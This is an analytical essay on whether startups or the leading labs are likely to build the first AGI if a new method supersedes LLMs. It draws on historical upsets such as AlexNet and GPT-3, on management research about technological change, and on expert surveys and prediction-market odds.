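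The point about computing power is weaker. Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether a brain-like algorithm would need so little, so the point describes his scenario without making it more likely. If LLMs tell us little about other algorithms, their history also gives little support to his figure of 30 person-years. His reply therefore makes the measurements less relevant to his view, but leaves that view with very little measured support. Byrnes also acknowledges that he has never trained an LLM, and the same commenter lists many techniques that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test.

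Byrnes's estimates give some support to the earlier objection that the first working version would be expensive. He thinks engineers might make an early, slapdash implementation about 20 times cheaper to run without changing the learning algorithm. As a rough illustration, if the algorithm could later be made ten times more efficient as well, the first version would cost 200 times as much as the finished one. His $8,000 training run would then cost $1.6 million, which a startup could still afford.

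Byrnes's tenfold estimate also starts just after the transformer arrived, which is consistent with his claim that progress is quick only once a new paradigm exists. But the transformer is the closest measured precedent for a big change in how AI learns, and it helped developers with the most computing power far more than anyone else. That is a reason to move some probability from new methods that need little computing power to ones that need a lot, though one precedent shouldn't settle the matter. If the doubtful forecaster in the first worked example moves 0.1 of probability in that direction, the newcomers' chance falls from 0.325 to 0.275.

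## How often leaders have been overtaken by a new approach

Google invented the transformer and had more computing power than almost anyone, but OpenAI was the first to use the transformer to build a very large language model. If large labs are usually this slow to scale up new ideas, forecasters shouldn't count on them to adopt a new route in time to keep their lead. Two other changes of method since 2010 are also relevant: the image-recognition network AlexNet and the first reasoning models.

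| | AlexNet | Transformer | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led beforehand | Groups at NEC, Xerox and several universities | Google | OpenAI |
| Who had the idea | Neural-network researchers, over decades | Google, 2017 | Google and university researchers, and OpenAI |
| Who exploited it first | University of Toronto, 2012 | OpenAI, 2020 | OpenAI, 2024 |
| How long others took | About a year | Up to two years | About four months |

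### AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. From 2010 to 2017, teams' programs competed each year to sort some of them into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per picture, and a picture counted as an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that a team from NEC and two American universities won in 2010 with an error rate of 28.2%, and that Xerox's European research centre won in 2011 with 25.8%. Both used hand-designed visual features. Nobody entered a deep neural network in either year, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019).

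In 2012, a team with a new approach overtook the leaders in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, used a deep neural network to cut the error rate to 16.4%. The runner-up's error rate was 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the previous year's winner.

The idea behind AlexNet was old. Hsu recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (2025) that Yann LeCun had used the same kind of network to read handwritten numbers while working in Toronto, and that a Swiss laboratory's network, DanNet, won four image contests in 2011. Those contests used smaller datasets, and DanNet's wins changed few minds. The Toronto team applied the method to a much bigger dataset, and Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network on a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Gwern Branwen estimates in *The Scaling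 Hypothesis* (2020) that the machine cost about $1,500.

Most competitors switched within a year, though some did it much better than others. The startup Clarifai won in 2013 with an error rate of 11.7%. Andrew Howard, who entered that year as a one-man consultancy, got 13.6%, beating AlexNet as well as teams that included researchers from Microsoft (16.1%) and IBM (20.7%). The University of Tokyo, which had come second in 2012, got 24.4% with three of the same researchers. Google won in 2014.

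By then Google also owned the Toronto team's company. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had offered Hinton $12 million for the work, according to Technology Times. He instead founded a three-person company with his students and took bids for it by email from Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, a two-year-old startup. Google bought it for $44 million in March 2013, though it had no product, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*. Krizhevsky had presented the network five months earlier at a conference where, Hsu writes, veteran researchers weren't convinced.

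So a newcomer beat the specialists, and then a rich company, Google, bought the newcomer. Google probably found the new method easier to accept because it had no lead in the contest to defend. But the purchase didn't secure Sutskever's expertise for long, since he left in 2015 to co-found OpenAI.

### Why OpenAI scaled the transformer first

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. DeepMind, owned by Google, was concentrating on reinforcement learning but could have afforded the same experiment. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation to train as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. *Are we in an AI overhang?* puts GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff, at a time when Google was spending about $20 billion a year on research and development.

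Branwen's essay, written in the months after the announcement, offers an explanation based on the *scaling hypothesis*, the idea that intelligence comes from simple networks and learning rules applied to varied experience at enormous scale. A network that predicts text first learns spelling and grammar. To fix the harder errors that remain, a big enough network has to learn something about the world, such as that ice cream in a freezer won't melt. Branwen had expected these gains to shrink before models reached GPT-3's size. They didn't, and he concluded that much bigger models would be worth building.

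He thought OpenAI's rivals didn't believe this. In his account, DeepMind held a weaker version of the hypothesis. It expected AGI to need many separate algorithms, roughly one for each function of a mammal's brain, which researchers would have to invent one by one over another decade or two. DeepMind would readily scale up an algorithm once it worked. Google's other main AI group, Google Brain, was too focused on practical products to spend money on such a speculative bet.

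OpenAI also had less to lose if scaling failed, because it had no hope of beating DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. This is close to the economic model described earlier, in which a firm that has fallen far behind switches to an eccentric method. Branwen expected success to bring in money for more computing power, which would produce better models and more money. He thought rivals could copy GPT-3 fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions" and wouldn't admit their mistake until it was too late.

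He was right that money wasn't what held the rivals back. Five months after GPT-3, nobody had announced a comparable model bigger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as GPT-3. He was also right that scaling would keep working and pay for itself. But this upset still needed a very rich backer, and OpenAI was better funded than the essay implies. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019.

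The essay was wrong about how long the rivals' doubts would last. In May 2022, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and DeepMind and Google Brain were making scaling a priority. A passage by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, quoted in Gwern's original essay, predicts this better than the essay's own argument does. Wiener wrote that the most important secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, and that once other scientists knew this, they would need only a few years to build one themselves. OpenAI similarly showed its rivals that a model like GPT-3 could be built when it published the results.

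In 2022 Branwen also predicted that the big companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. He later called this his "most important wrong prediction". ChatGPT's success that November alarmed Google so much that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and told the combined group to build a competitor, Gemini.

Google needed less than two years to start building models on GPT-3's scale, but about three and a half to release Gemini. Its earlier refusal to release the chatbot Meena suggests that caution about products caused much of the delay in releasing Gemini. Such caution matters less in a race to AGI, because a lab can build human-level AI without selling it. The time Google took to start building large models is therefore a better guide to how far a new approach can set a leader back, and it was still long enough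 to lose a short race.

According to Gwern, the merger ended work on Gato, a DeepMind system that used one network for games, robotics and conversation. He had expected a successor to become a general-purpose agent. A lab that rushes to catch up on one new approach may drop the research that would have led to the next.

### Reasoning models

The change to reasoning models went better for the leader. In 2022, researchers at Google showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a model to do this well, and released a preview of the model, o1, on 12 September 2024. The company hid the model's full reasoning from users and didn't publish the training method.

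The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. R1 roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek published the model's parameters and described how it had trained them. Google had released an experimental reasoning model in December, and Anthropic followed in February.

DeepSeek had caught up with o1, but not necessarily with OpenAI, which had announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1 came out. Unlike most newcomers, DeepSeek also already had a good language model, V3, which it trained further to make R1. The short delay is therefore good evidence of how quickly experienced labs can copy a refinement to LLMs, even without instructions, but much weaker evidence of how quickly they could copy a method that didn't start from an LLM.

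### What happened in other industries

Economists and management researchers have studied many more changes of technology than AI has had. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson proposed that the effect of such a change on established firms depends on what it does to their skills. A *competence-destroying* change requires new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product, whereas a *competence-enhancing* one builds on what firms already know, according to the definitions quoted in Rothaermel and Hill's *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (2005). Tushman and Anderson expected the first kind to help new firms and the second to strengthen old ones. Their study of airlines, cement and minicomputers supported this, according to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, although the airlines had no competence-destroying changes.

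That theory doesn't easily explain why a firm with all the right skills can still lose. In the mid-1950s, RCA's engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony, then small and fairly new, used such radios to enter the American market, and for years it made them with technology licensed from RCA. Similarly, Google researchers invented the transformer, which OpenAI then used to build ChatGPT.

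Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, explain such cases by separating a product's parts from the way the parts fit together. They use the example of a company that makes ceiling fans:

- **Incremental:** the company improves the blades or the motor. The basic design stays the same.
- **Modular:** one part works on a new principle, but it connects to the others as before. Their example here is a telephone with a digital dial instead of an analogue one.
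- **Architectural:** the parts are familiar but fit together differently, as in a portable fan.
- **Radical:** both the parts and the connections change, as in central air conditioning.

Architectural changes, which alter how a product's parts connect, are dangerous to a firm because they look small. A firm divides its engineers into teams that match the parts of its current product, and the teams learn which problems they can safely ignore. When the connections change, the teams can no longer rely on those habits, but the firm gets no warning.

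Their main evidence comes from the industry that makes machines for projecting circuit patterns onto silicon chips. It went through four architectural changes between the 1960s and the 1980s, and a new entrant took the lead each time. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales of one generation of machines but 10% of the next. GCA led that next generation with 55%, but had 12% of the following one, which Nikon led with 70%. In nearly every case, the old leader had invested heavily in the new technology.

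Kasper Instruments, for example, supplied about half the market for machines that pressed a patterned mask against the silicon. In 1973 it was the first to sell one that could also hold the mask slightly above the surface, which caused less damage. The mechanism that set the gap now mattered far more, but Kasper only slightly modified its old one. When customers complained, Kasper mostly blamed the customers' processing errors, which had usually been the cause before. Canon then introduced a machine with a redesigned mechanism. Kasper's engineers examined it and judged it "merely a copy" of their own. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

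Henderson and Clark chose this industry partly because it had several such upsets, so we can't infer from it how often leaders lose in general. It does show that a firm can spend money on a new approach without absorbing it. A later study by Henderson, summarised in AcaWiki's *Underinvestment and incompetence as responses to radical innovation*, also found that established firms invested heavily in new technologies but used them less successfully than entrants did.

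Rothaermel and Hill followed firms in four industries over 26 years, during which each industry went through a technological change that made firms' existing technical skills obsolete. They predicted that established firms would do worse if bringing the new technology to market required only things that anyone could buy or rent, and better if it required specialised assets that those firms already owned, because entrants would have to work with them. The results broadly supported both predictions. The CAT scanner illustrates the second. EMI introduced it but lost the market to General Electric, which had a reputation and a service network in hospitals.

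This is the most encouraging evidence for today's large labs, but it concerns business performance, not who makes the discovery. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, a study of cancer-drug research, notes that such assets can help established firms keep their market share even when entrants outdo them at research. A race to AGI is a research contest. Google's billions of users would help it sell someone else's invention, but only assets that speed up the research itself, such as data centres, would help it get there first.

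Other research, however, has found advantages for established firms. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation* describes work by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul, who found that these firms were more likely than smaller ones to pursue technological opportunities and more likely to succeed. In household and office products, entrants introduced most radical innovations before the Second World War, but established firms introduced most of them in the half-century after it. The company that introduces a technology may not end up leading the market. Sood and Tellis point out that Optel introduced liquid-crystal displays, but Samsung became the market leader.

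### What kind of change each route would be

Each rival route to AGI would threaten the large labs in a different way. None of these routes has produced a finished system, so the table is a judgement based on how their supporters describe them. "Architectural" is used here in Henderson and Clark's sense and does not refer to the structure of a neural network.

| Route | Kind of change | What the large labs would keep | What would cause them trouble |
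|---|---|---|---|
| LLM that learns continually | Architectural | Models, chips, data and most skills | Training and use would no longer be separate stages |
| Neurosymbolic system with an LLM inside | Modular or architectural | Nearly everything | Making the two parts work together |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | Architectural, and destroys some skills | Chips and reinforcement-learning expertise | Their text-trained models would lose much of their value |
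| World model | Modular if added to an LLM, radical if it replaces one | Chips and skill at training large networks | New data and something new to predict |
| Brain-like algorithm | Radical | Money and researchers | Data centres and text would matter much less |

AlexNet made existing skills obsolete, as a brain-like algorithm would. Researchers who had spent years designing visual features found that a network could learn better ones. Reasoning models had the opposite effect. They made a good language model more valuable, and the companies that owned one adopted the approach within months.

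Continual learning looks like the safest change for the large labs, but Kasper's experience gives some reason to doubt this. A lab today trains a model, tests it, freezes it and releases it, and its teams and benchmarks suit that sequence. If a startup built a model that started out mediocre and improved for months on the job, a large lab might repeat Kasper's mistake by running its usual tests on the first day and seeing only a worse LLM. The danger is smaller than it was for Kasper because the leading labs already know that continual learning is missing and are working on it, though they could be working on the wrong version.

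If world models replace LLMs, as LeCun expects, Google would still have its chips, video and experience training huge networks, but the organisation it built around Gemini could become a handicap.

Byrnes's brain-like algorithm is the worst case for the leading labs, because it would make their main skills obsolete and a developer could rent everything else it needed. Rothaermel and Hill expect established firms to decline under those conditions. The research on other industries therefore supports giving newcomers better odds on a method that needs little compute than on a compute-heavy one, as the first worked example did, but it doesn't show how much better those odds should be.

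### How far three cases can be trusted

Two of the three AI cases ended with a new leader. Even if the cases were a random sample, and every underlying rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 90%.

These cases aren't a random sample, either. People remember AlexNet and GPT-3 because those approaches won, and rarely record the times a leader was right to ignore a new method. Gwern gives some possible examples. He was once very interested in programs that search automatically for better network designs, but later concluded that they had wasted computing power compared with enlarging a standard model. In 2022 he was watching attempts to remove attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and by 2025 the results were still distinctly worse. Counting every such approach would give a much lower rate of overtaking, perhaps a few percent.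 But the forecast depends on the chance that a newcomer wins *given* that a new route works, so the failed approaches don't affect it.

A more serious problem is that entering the field used to cost far less. Krizhevsky's computer cost less than many used cars. GPT-3's computing bill was over 3,000 times the price of that computer, and GPT-6 Astra needed more than 100,000 specialised chips. A newcomer can't repeat what OpenAI did in 2020 unless its method is far more efficient or its investors are far richer. Every large lab has also now seen Google lose a lead in AI to a startup with a strange idea, which had never happened to Google before. They have learned from it, and most are funding some alternatives of their own.

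### Taking the lead and finishing first

None of the three episodes ended the race. OpenAI's advantage after GPT-3 was real, but Google has since caught up.

The table shows a newcomer's chance of winning for different lengths of time between the breakthrough and AGI, using catch-up delays from R1, the spread of GPT-3-sized models and Gemini. These illustrative figures assume that the newcomer wins only if it reaches AGI before a large lab catches up, and that after the breakthrough, the chance of AGI arriving in any given month, if it hasn't already, stays the same.

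| Time a large lab takes to catch up | AGI takes one year on average | AGI takes five years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28% | 6% |
| 2 years | 86% | 33% |
| 3.5 years | 97% | 50% |

These figures are somewhat too low, because a newcomer doesn't automatically lose once a rival catches up. But they show why the same history can support opposite forecasts. Someone who expects it to take a long time to get from the new idea to AGI can accept that Google was two years late with large language models and still expect a large lab to reach AGI first. But anyone who agrees with Byrnes that the last stretch will take two years at most should worry that a lab that late might not catch up in time.

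OpenAI also published GPT-3 within months of training it, and the Toronto team entered a public contest, so neither case shows how long the large labs would take to catch up with a startup that kept its method secret.

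## What forecasters have predicted, and how they allowed for overtaking

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about which route will lead to human-level AI, and forecasting sites have collected odds on who will build it first. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of who would build it first if it came by a particular route. We can therefore learn little about overtaking from the existing forecasts, and some of them are hard to reconcile with one another.

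### Surveys about routes

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. All but four did AI research. One question was about the kind of software behind the first AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* lists the eight options, which were seven specific techniques (including neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning and a large hand-coded store of knowledge) and an "integrative design" that combined several of them.

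A strong majority favoured the integrative design. Probability theory was the most popular single technique, but only a few people strongly supported it.

Participants also doubted that money would help much. Asked to imagine an extra $100 billion a year for AGI research, they changed their predicted dates by only a few years, though a typo gave some of them the figure of $1 billion. Many thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers. Several wanted modest funding for many groups with different approaches, and warned against a crash programme built on a single approach. They cited the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had plenty of money but followed a single paradigm.

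They were half right about the transformer. A small team invented it with very little computing power, but turning it into today's models took vast spending on one approach, which these experts had advised against. The integrative answer is harder to grade. Today's agents combine an LLM with search, memory and other software, but nearly all their ability comes from the LLM, and a definition of "integrative" broad enough to include them would include almost any finished product.

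The questionnaire also covered developers, but the researchers asked only how dangerous each would be, not which would get there first. Participants estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if an open-source project, the US military or a private company built the first AI to pass the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human. Four people put it above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same estimate for every developer, so most thought the risk depended on who succeeded first.

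Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger survey from 2012 and 2013, with 170 replies from 549 people. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to AI that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 answers, including these:

| Approach | Share who chose it |
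|---|---|
| Cognitive science, the study of the mind | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental abilities | 42.0% |
| Learning methods taken from neuroscience | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster chips | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| A method completely unknown at the time | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
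| Bayesian nets | 2.6% |

The survey began in November 2012, soon after AlexNet had won its contest with a neural network, fast chips and a large dataset. Those three came fourth, fifth and sixth in the survey, and at most 35.5% of respondents can have chosen all of them. Cognitive science came first but has contributed much less to LLMs than those three have. Bayesian nets, which apply probability theory, came last. The respondents' choices can't be fully judged until somebody builds AGI. If Steven Byrnes is right that AGI will copy the brain's learning algorithm, the 42% who chose neuroscience will have predicted well.

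It's also unclear whether the one-third of respondents who expected help from an unknown method were right. The transformer hadn't been invented in 2013, but it is a kind of neural network, which everybody in the field already knew about. Whether it counts as a new method depends on how big a change has to be to qualify, and respondents each had to decide that for themselves.

The results also depend on who replied. Of the 170 replies, 115 came from people who had attended at least one of three conferences that the researchers organised or hosted, and only 29 came from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Whole brain emulation (copying a particular brain in software) appealed to 46% of respondents from the two AGI conferences and to none of the most-cited authors.

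Müller and Bostrom wondered whether people who favoured certain approaches, such as embodied systems, would expect AGI later, but they found no such pattern. This is surprising, because how people think AGI will be built should affect how long they expect it to take. Respondents could choose several approaches, which may have blurred the differences, or they may have picked their dates without thinking much about routes.

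### How Bostrom linked the route to the winner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom came closer to connecting the route to who gets there first in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, although he gave no odds. He argued that some routes require a big project. Emulating a brain would take many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. Improving human brains with drugs, genetics or implants would probably take a whole industry. Governments would find it hard to overlook projects on that scale.

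He was less sure about AI. If the system had many parts that needed careful tuning, and then needed a lot of hand-prepared knowledge, a large organisation would probably build it. If it depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or even one person might make the final breakthrough, especially if most earlier work was public. A small software project would also be much easier to hide. Byrnes's scenario is an extreme version of the case where a few basic principles are enough.

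LLMs don't fit either description well. Their basic principles are simple, but the best ones need so much computing power and data that it takes an enormous organisation to build them. So a small team has a chance only if the design is both simple and cheap to train.

Bostrom then used a table of past technology races to estimate how long a leader stays ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb four years after the United States, and its first fusion device about a year after. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union, and its first person into space within a month of the Soviet Union. Bostrom concluded that a lead of a few months to a few years is typical.

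Whether such a lead is enough depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts, so a lead of months could give it what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, enough power to dominate the world. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues from historical cases that a leader might gain that advantage even if progress is more gradual.

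These races show how quickly a rival can reproduce something it knows is possible. We can learn much less from them about how often a rival overtakes the leader with a different method, because the followers mostly built the same kind of device as the leader. The closest comparison in AI is DeepSeek's four-month effort to reproduce OpenAI's o1.

Katja Grace (2014) raised a further difficulty for a small project in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of the same chapter. Until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which is therefore presumably improving about as fast. A small team could get ahead only with an idea that outsiders weren't using, which is why secrecy matters so much to Byrnes's scenario.

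### What the crowd expects

Metaculus, a site that combines many people's probability estimates, opened *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025) in August 2025. One reading from that year gave Alphabet, which owns Google, 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. Manifold, where people trade with play money and the prices serve as probabilities, has a similar market called *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*

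| | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, 7 June 2026 | Manifold, April 2025 | Manifold, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 61 | 78 | 51 | 60 |
| Google | 35.2% | 33.1% | 20% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 21.5% | 21.6% | 31% | 29% |
| Anthropic | 17.7% | 26.4% | 16% | 12% |
| Everyone else | 25.6% | 18.9% | 33% | 36% |

Anthropic's odds on Metaculus rose the most between November and June, mainly because forecasters gave less probability to organisations outside the three large labs. In June those organisations had 18.9% between them, with 10.5 points for "Other", down from 14% earlier in 2026, and the rest split between two more options. By October, 98 people had forecast on the question. The June odds are too old to show how forecasters see the race today, since GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and METR's assessment of Anthropic all came later.

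Few people made these forecasts, and the two sites had different favourites in November 2025. The favourite also varies between Manifold's own markets. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was the favourite in two of them, while OpenAI was ahead in the one above.

When Google held first place on Metaculus in November 2025, it was also first in LMArena's user votes, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2025). In February 2026 it was first on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, according to another Good Judgment Open page. Its models later fell well behind on the Artificial Analysis index and didn't recover until the autumn.

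The odds come without reasons, so we can't tell whether people were following the rankings, backing Google's money and chips, or trusting its research record. Those reasons matter to anyone who doubts that LLMs will lead to human-level AI. If the missing idea turns out to need little computing power, a forecaster who picked Google for its chips should lower its odds, while one who picked it for the breadth of its research might raise them.

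### The rules behind the odds

Manifold's market requires an AI that can do at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 as well as professionals earning up to the median salary in each. The AI doesn't need a body. If AI researchers widely agreed that AGI had arrived, their consensus would override this test. The winner is the first organisation to reveal such a system publicly, so a lab that kept its AGI secret could lose to one that built it later.

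The market closes at the end of 2029. If nobody has AGI by then, it pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so the price combines two forecasts. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by the deadline. Newcomers have a 25% chance of winning if it does, and a 5% chance of being furthest ahead if it doesn't. A fair price for newcomers is then 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 13%, about half their chance of winning if AGI arrives by the deadline. The market also doesn't cover who would win after 2029, when a new route is most likely to matter.

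The rules can conflict when one company absorbs another. If Meta bought Anthropic and Anthropic's researchers led the work, Anthropic would win. But the option for "another specific company" excludes subsidiaries of the companies already listed. So if Google bought an unlisted startup whose team then built AGI, the startup would win under the first rule and Google under the second. Google's purchase of the Toronto team behind AlexNet shows that this could easily happen, and it is the case in which overtaking has to be distinguished from absorption.

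### What "Other" leaves out

Forecasters with very different views could arrive at the 10.5% for "Other" on Metaculus. Suppose, for illustration, that this figure is the newcomers' chance of winning, and that they win 5% of the time if LLMs get there first, as in the first worked example. A forecaster who gives newcomers a 47% chance on any new route, the average for the two new methods in that example, would have to give LLMs an 87% chance of getting there first. One who expects the large labs to absorb most ideas, and gives newcomers only 15% on a new route, would have to give LLMs just 45%.

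If both forecasters became certain that LLMs had failed, one would raise the newcomers' chance to 47% and the other only to 15%. A reader can't tell from a single figure for "Other" which reaction to expect.

"Other" also combines different kinds of upset. It would include a Chinese company that overtook the leaders on their own route by building a better LLM. But if Google won with a world model that didn't use an LLM, "Other" would lose even though the route had changed completely. Manifold's market is a little more informative because it divides the outsiders into groups. In November 2025 it gave 10% to an unlisted company, 9% to governments and 0.7% to universities, independent researchers and non-profits. Meta and Elon Musk's companies had the remaining 16%.

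"Other" has won at least once, in Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, which closed in November 2025 with "Another organization" as the winner. The 23 forecasters had given it 28%, just behind OpenAI at 29%. This result doesn't show that crowds underrate newcomers in general, because events given a 28% chance should happen more than a quarter of the time, and the contest capped the computing power entrants could use, which removed the large labs' main advantage.

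Other questions cover new competitors. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 49.8% chance that, before 2030, no more than one new lab would become a leading lab within two years of its founding, and a 32.9% chance that two or three would. In November 2025, the page for *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) showed two or three as the most likely outcome, at 45.2%.

What we can learn from such forecasts depends largely on how they define a leading lab. *Long list of AI questions*, a catalogue of possible forecasting questions, defines it as a lab that has recently done a training run at least 1% as large as the largest ever. That definition would include a startup that raised enough money to train an ordinary LLM at that scale, but exclude a university group that was about to build AGI with a brain-like algorithm that needs little compute.

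Scenarios usually deal with the problem by not naming real companies. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind, to avoid singling out a real one. That is reasonable in a story about how AI might develop, but it doesn't give the odds that a rival will overtake the leader. The AI Futures Project's later model has a single leading company, so it doesn't give them either.

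### Forecasts that are hard to reconcile

In July 2025, Metaculus' *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023) gave for-profit groups a 76% chance of developing it first. Another Metaculus question, about AGI, gave a for-profit corporation 90%. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, which is not the same as AGI, but that difference does not obviously explain why companies would be so much less likely to get there first.

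The way Metaculus collects the answers may explain part of the gap. The chances for the six types of group added up to 106% on the question about transformative AI, and those for companies, government projects and non-profits added up to 109% on the separate AGI questions. Some overlap is legitimate, because a company working on a government project might count as both. But people who estimate each option separately don't have to make the total 100%, and people who see six options side by side may give a few points to each.

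By October 2026, 129 forecasters put the chance that a for-profit corporation would get there first at 87%. That figure is nearly useless for judging newcomers, because AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence are companies too. A forecaster who was sure that a startup would beat Google could still answer 99%. The question about universities is more relevant, because Byrnes's small team might work at one. In October 2024, 92 people on Metaculus gave universities a median chance of 4%.

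Manifold traders were far more optimistic about new competitors than Metaculus forecasters were, mostly because the two sites defined "new" differently. In April 2025, the traders put a 90% chance on *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* That market counts a lab as new if it isn't on a fixed list of large companies and their subsidiaries, so DeepSeek qualified. On Metaculus, a lab has to reach the top within two years of its founding.

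Traders also argued over whether a small company could win by adjusting a model that a large lab had released. One pointed out that if the best model were open, dozens of adjusted versions could tie for first place, even though the large lab had paid for nearly all the training. The market's creator eventually excluded such versions. Releasing an improved copy of someone else's LLM would have earned a newcomer a place in the rankings without much improving its chance of building human-level AI first.

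Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system also moved, from February 2033 in June 2026 to November 2030 by October. If AGI comes sooner, new routes have less time to mature, so anyone who gave newcomers a 10.5% chance in June should probably have given them less by October, unless something else had improved their prospects. But the people who forecast dates may not be the same people who forecast winners, and Metaculus doesn't require the two sets of odds to agree.

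### Routes without winners

Crowds have also forecast the route. In October 2024, 267 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* gave a median probability of 95%. The mean was 84.8%, because some forecasters gave much lower probabilities. On a later page, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that brain emulation would be the first route to human-level digital intelligence.

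Deep learning covers far more than LLMs, so the 95% may not all expect today's leaders to stay ahead. Yann LeCun's world models use deep learning, and so did AlphaZero. Someone among the 95% could expect LeCun's startup to beat OpenAI.

Manifold's *Will AGI come from a company whose primary product involves selling* instead covers companies that mainly charge other software developers for access to their models. It stood at 67% with 88 traders. That is roughly a forecast that today's LLM sellers will reach AGI first, but traders couldn't agree on which companies it covers. The market's own examples include Google, although Google's main product is search.

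Another market, Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* to everyone, lists possible facts about both the route and the developer. It gave a 50% chance that the model's parameters would change while it ran, and a 34% chance that a Chinese company would develop it. The 50% may only be the starting price, since many other answers had the same figure. Even if both numbers are sound, the chance that both things turn out true could be anywhere from 0 to 34%. So if the first AGI does change its parameters while running, the chance that a Chinese company developed it could be anywhere from 0 to 68%.

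Manifold's market *If AI has an okay outcome because of a new paradigm* does make its forecast depend on the route, but its four traders are betting on how capable AI will have become before deep learning stalls, not on who will build what comes next.

No one appears to have published a separate forecast of the winner for each route. Forecasters therefore have to use their own judgement to estimate the numbers needed to calculate how much doubt about LLMs should change the odds.

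### Why these forecasts are hard to score

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration against, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. A weather forecaster can check this over a hundred days of forecasts, but the first AGI will arrive only once.

We would learn little about the odds even from the final result. Suppose one forecaster gives newcomers a 10% chance of winning and another gives them 20%. If a large lab wins, the first had put 90% on that outcome and the second 80%, so the result favours the first forecast by only nine to eight. A win for a newcomer would favour the second by two to one, which is still weak evidence. We would need dozens of races to tell reliably which forecast was better.

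The long wait for an answer is also a problem. Metaculus's question may not resolve until January 2076, and one of the site's scores uses the forecasts from four days after the question opened, so a better estimate made in 2026 can't improve that score.

Some real-money markets settle on companies' announcements, so that no one has to judge the AI itself. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* describes a market that pays out if a company officially says it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-level" don't count. Its price implied a 64% chance of such an announcement before 2029. *Forecasting AGI* warns that a company might announce AGI to promote its products, so these prices probably overstate the chance of actual AGI. In September, Greg Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, which came close to a company announcement but wasn't one.

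Outside judges don't settle the question either. The consultancy Forrester has already declared that AGI exists, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Its criteria, published in August 2025, are that software can learn new skills, collaborate with people and machines, and build its own tools. Manifold's threshold of 95% of remote jobs is far higher. Two carefully worded questions could therefore resolve years apart and have different winners.

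### A better set of questions

RAND recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, mainly so that governments can see how their choices would change the outcome. The same approach would work for routes. Forecasters would need to answer at least four questions about the same test for AGI:

1. When will the first system pass?
2. Which route will it use? The options should include LLMs that learn continually and other blends, as well as a route that isn't on the list.
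3. For each route, who will win if that route gets there first?
4. If the route is new, who will be the first to make it work, and who will own that team when the system passes?

The fourth question detects absorption. If a startup has the idea and Google owns the startup by the end, the answers record both facts, so nobody has to decide which company was the "real" winner.

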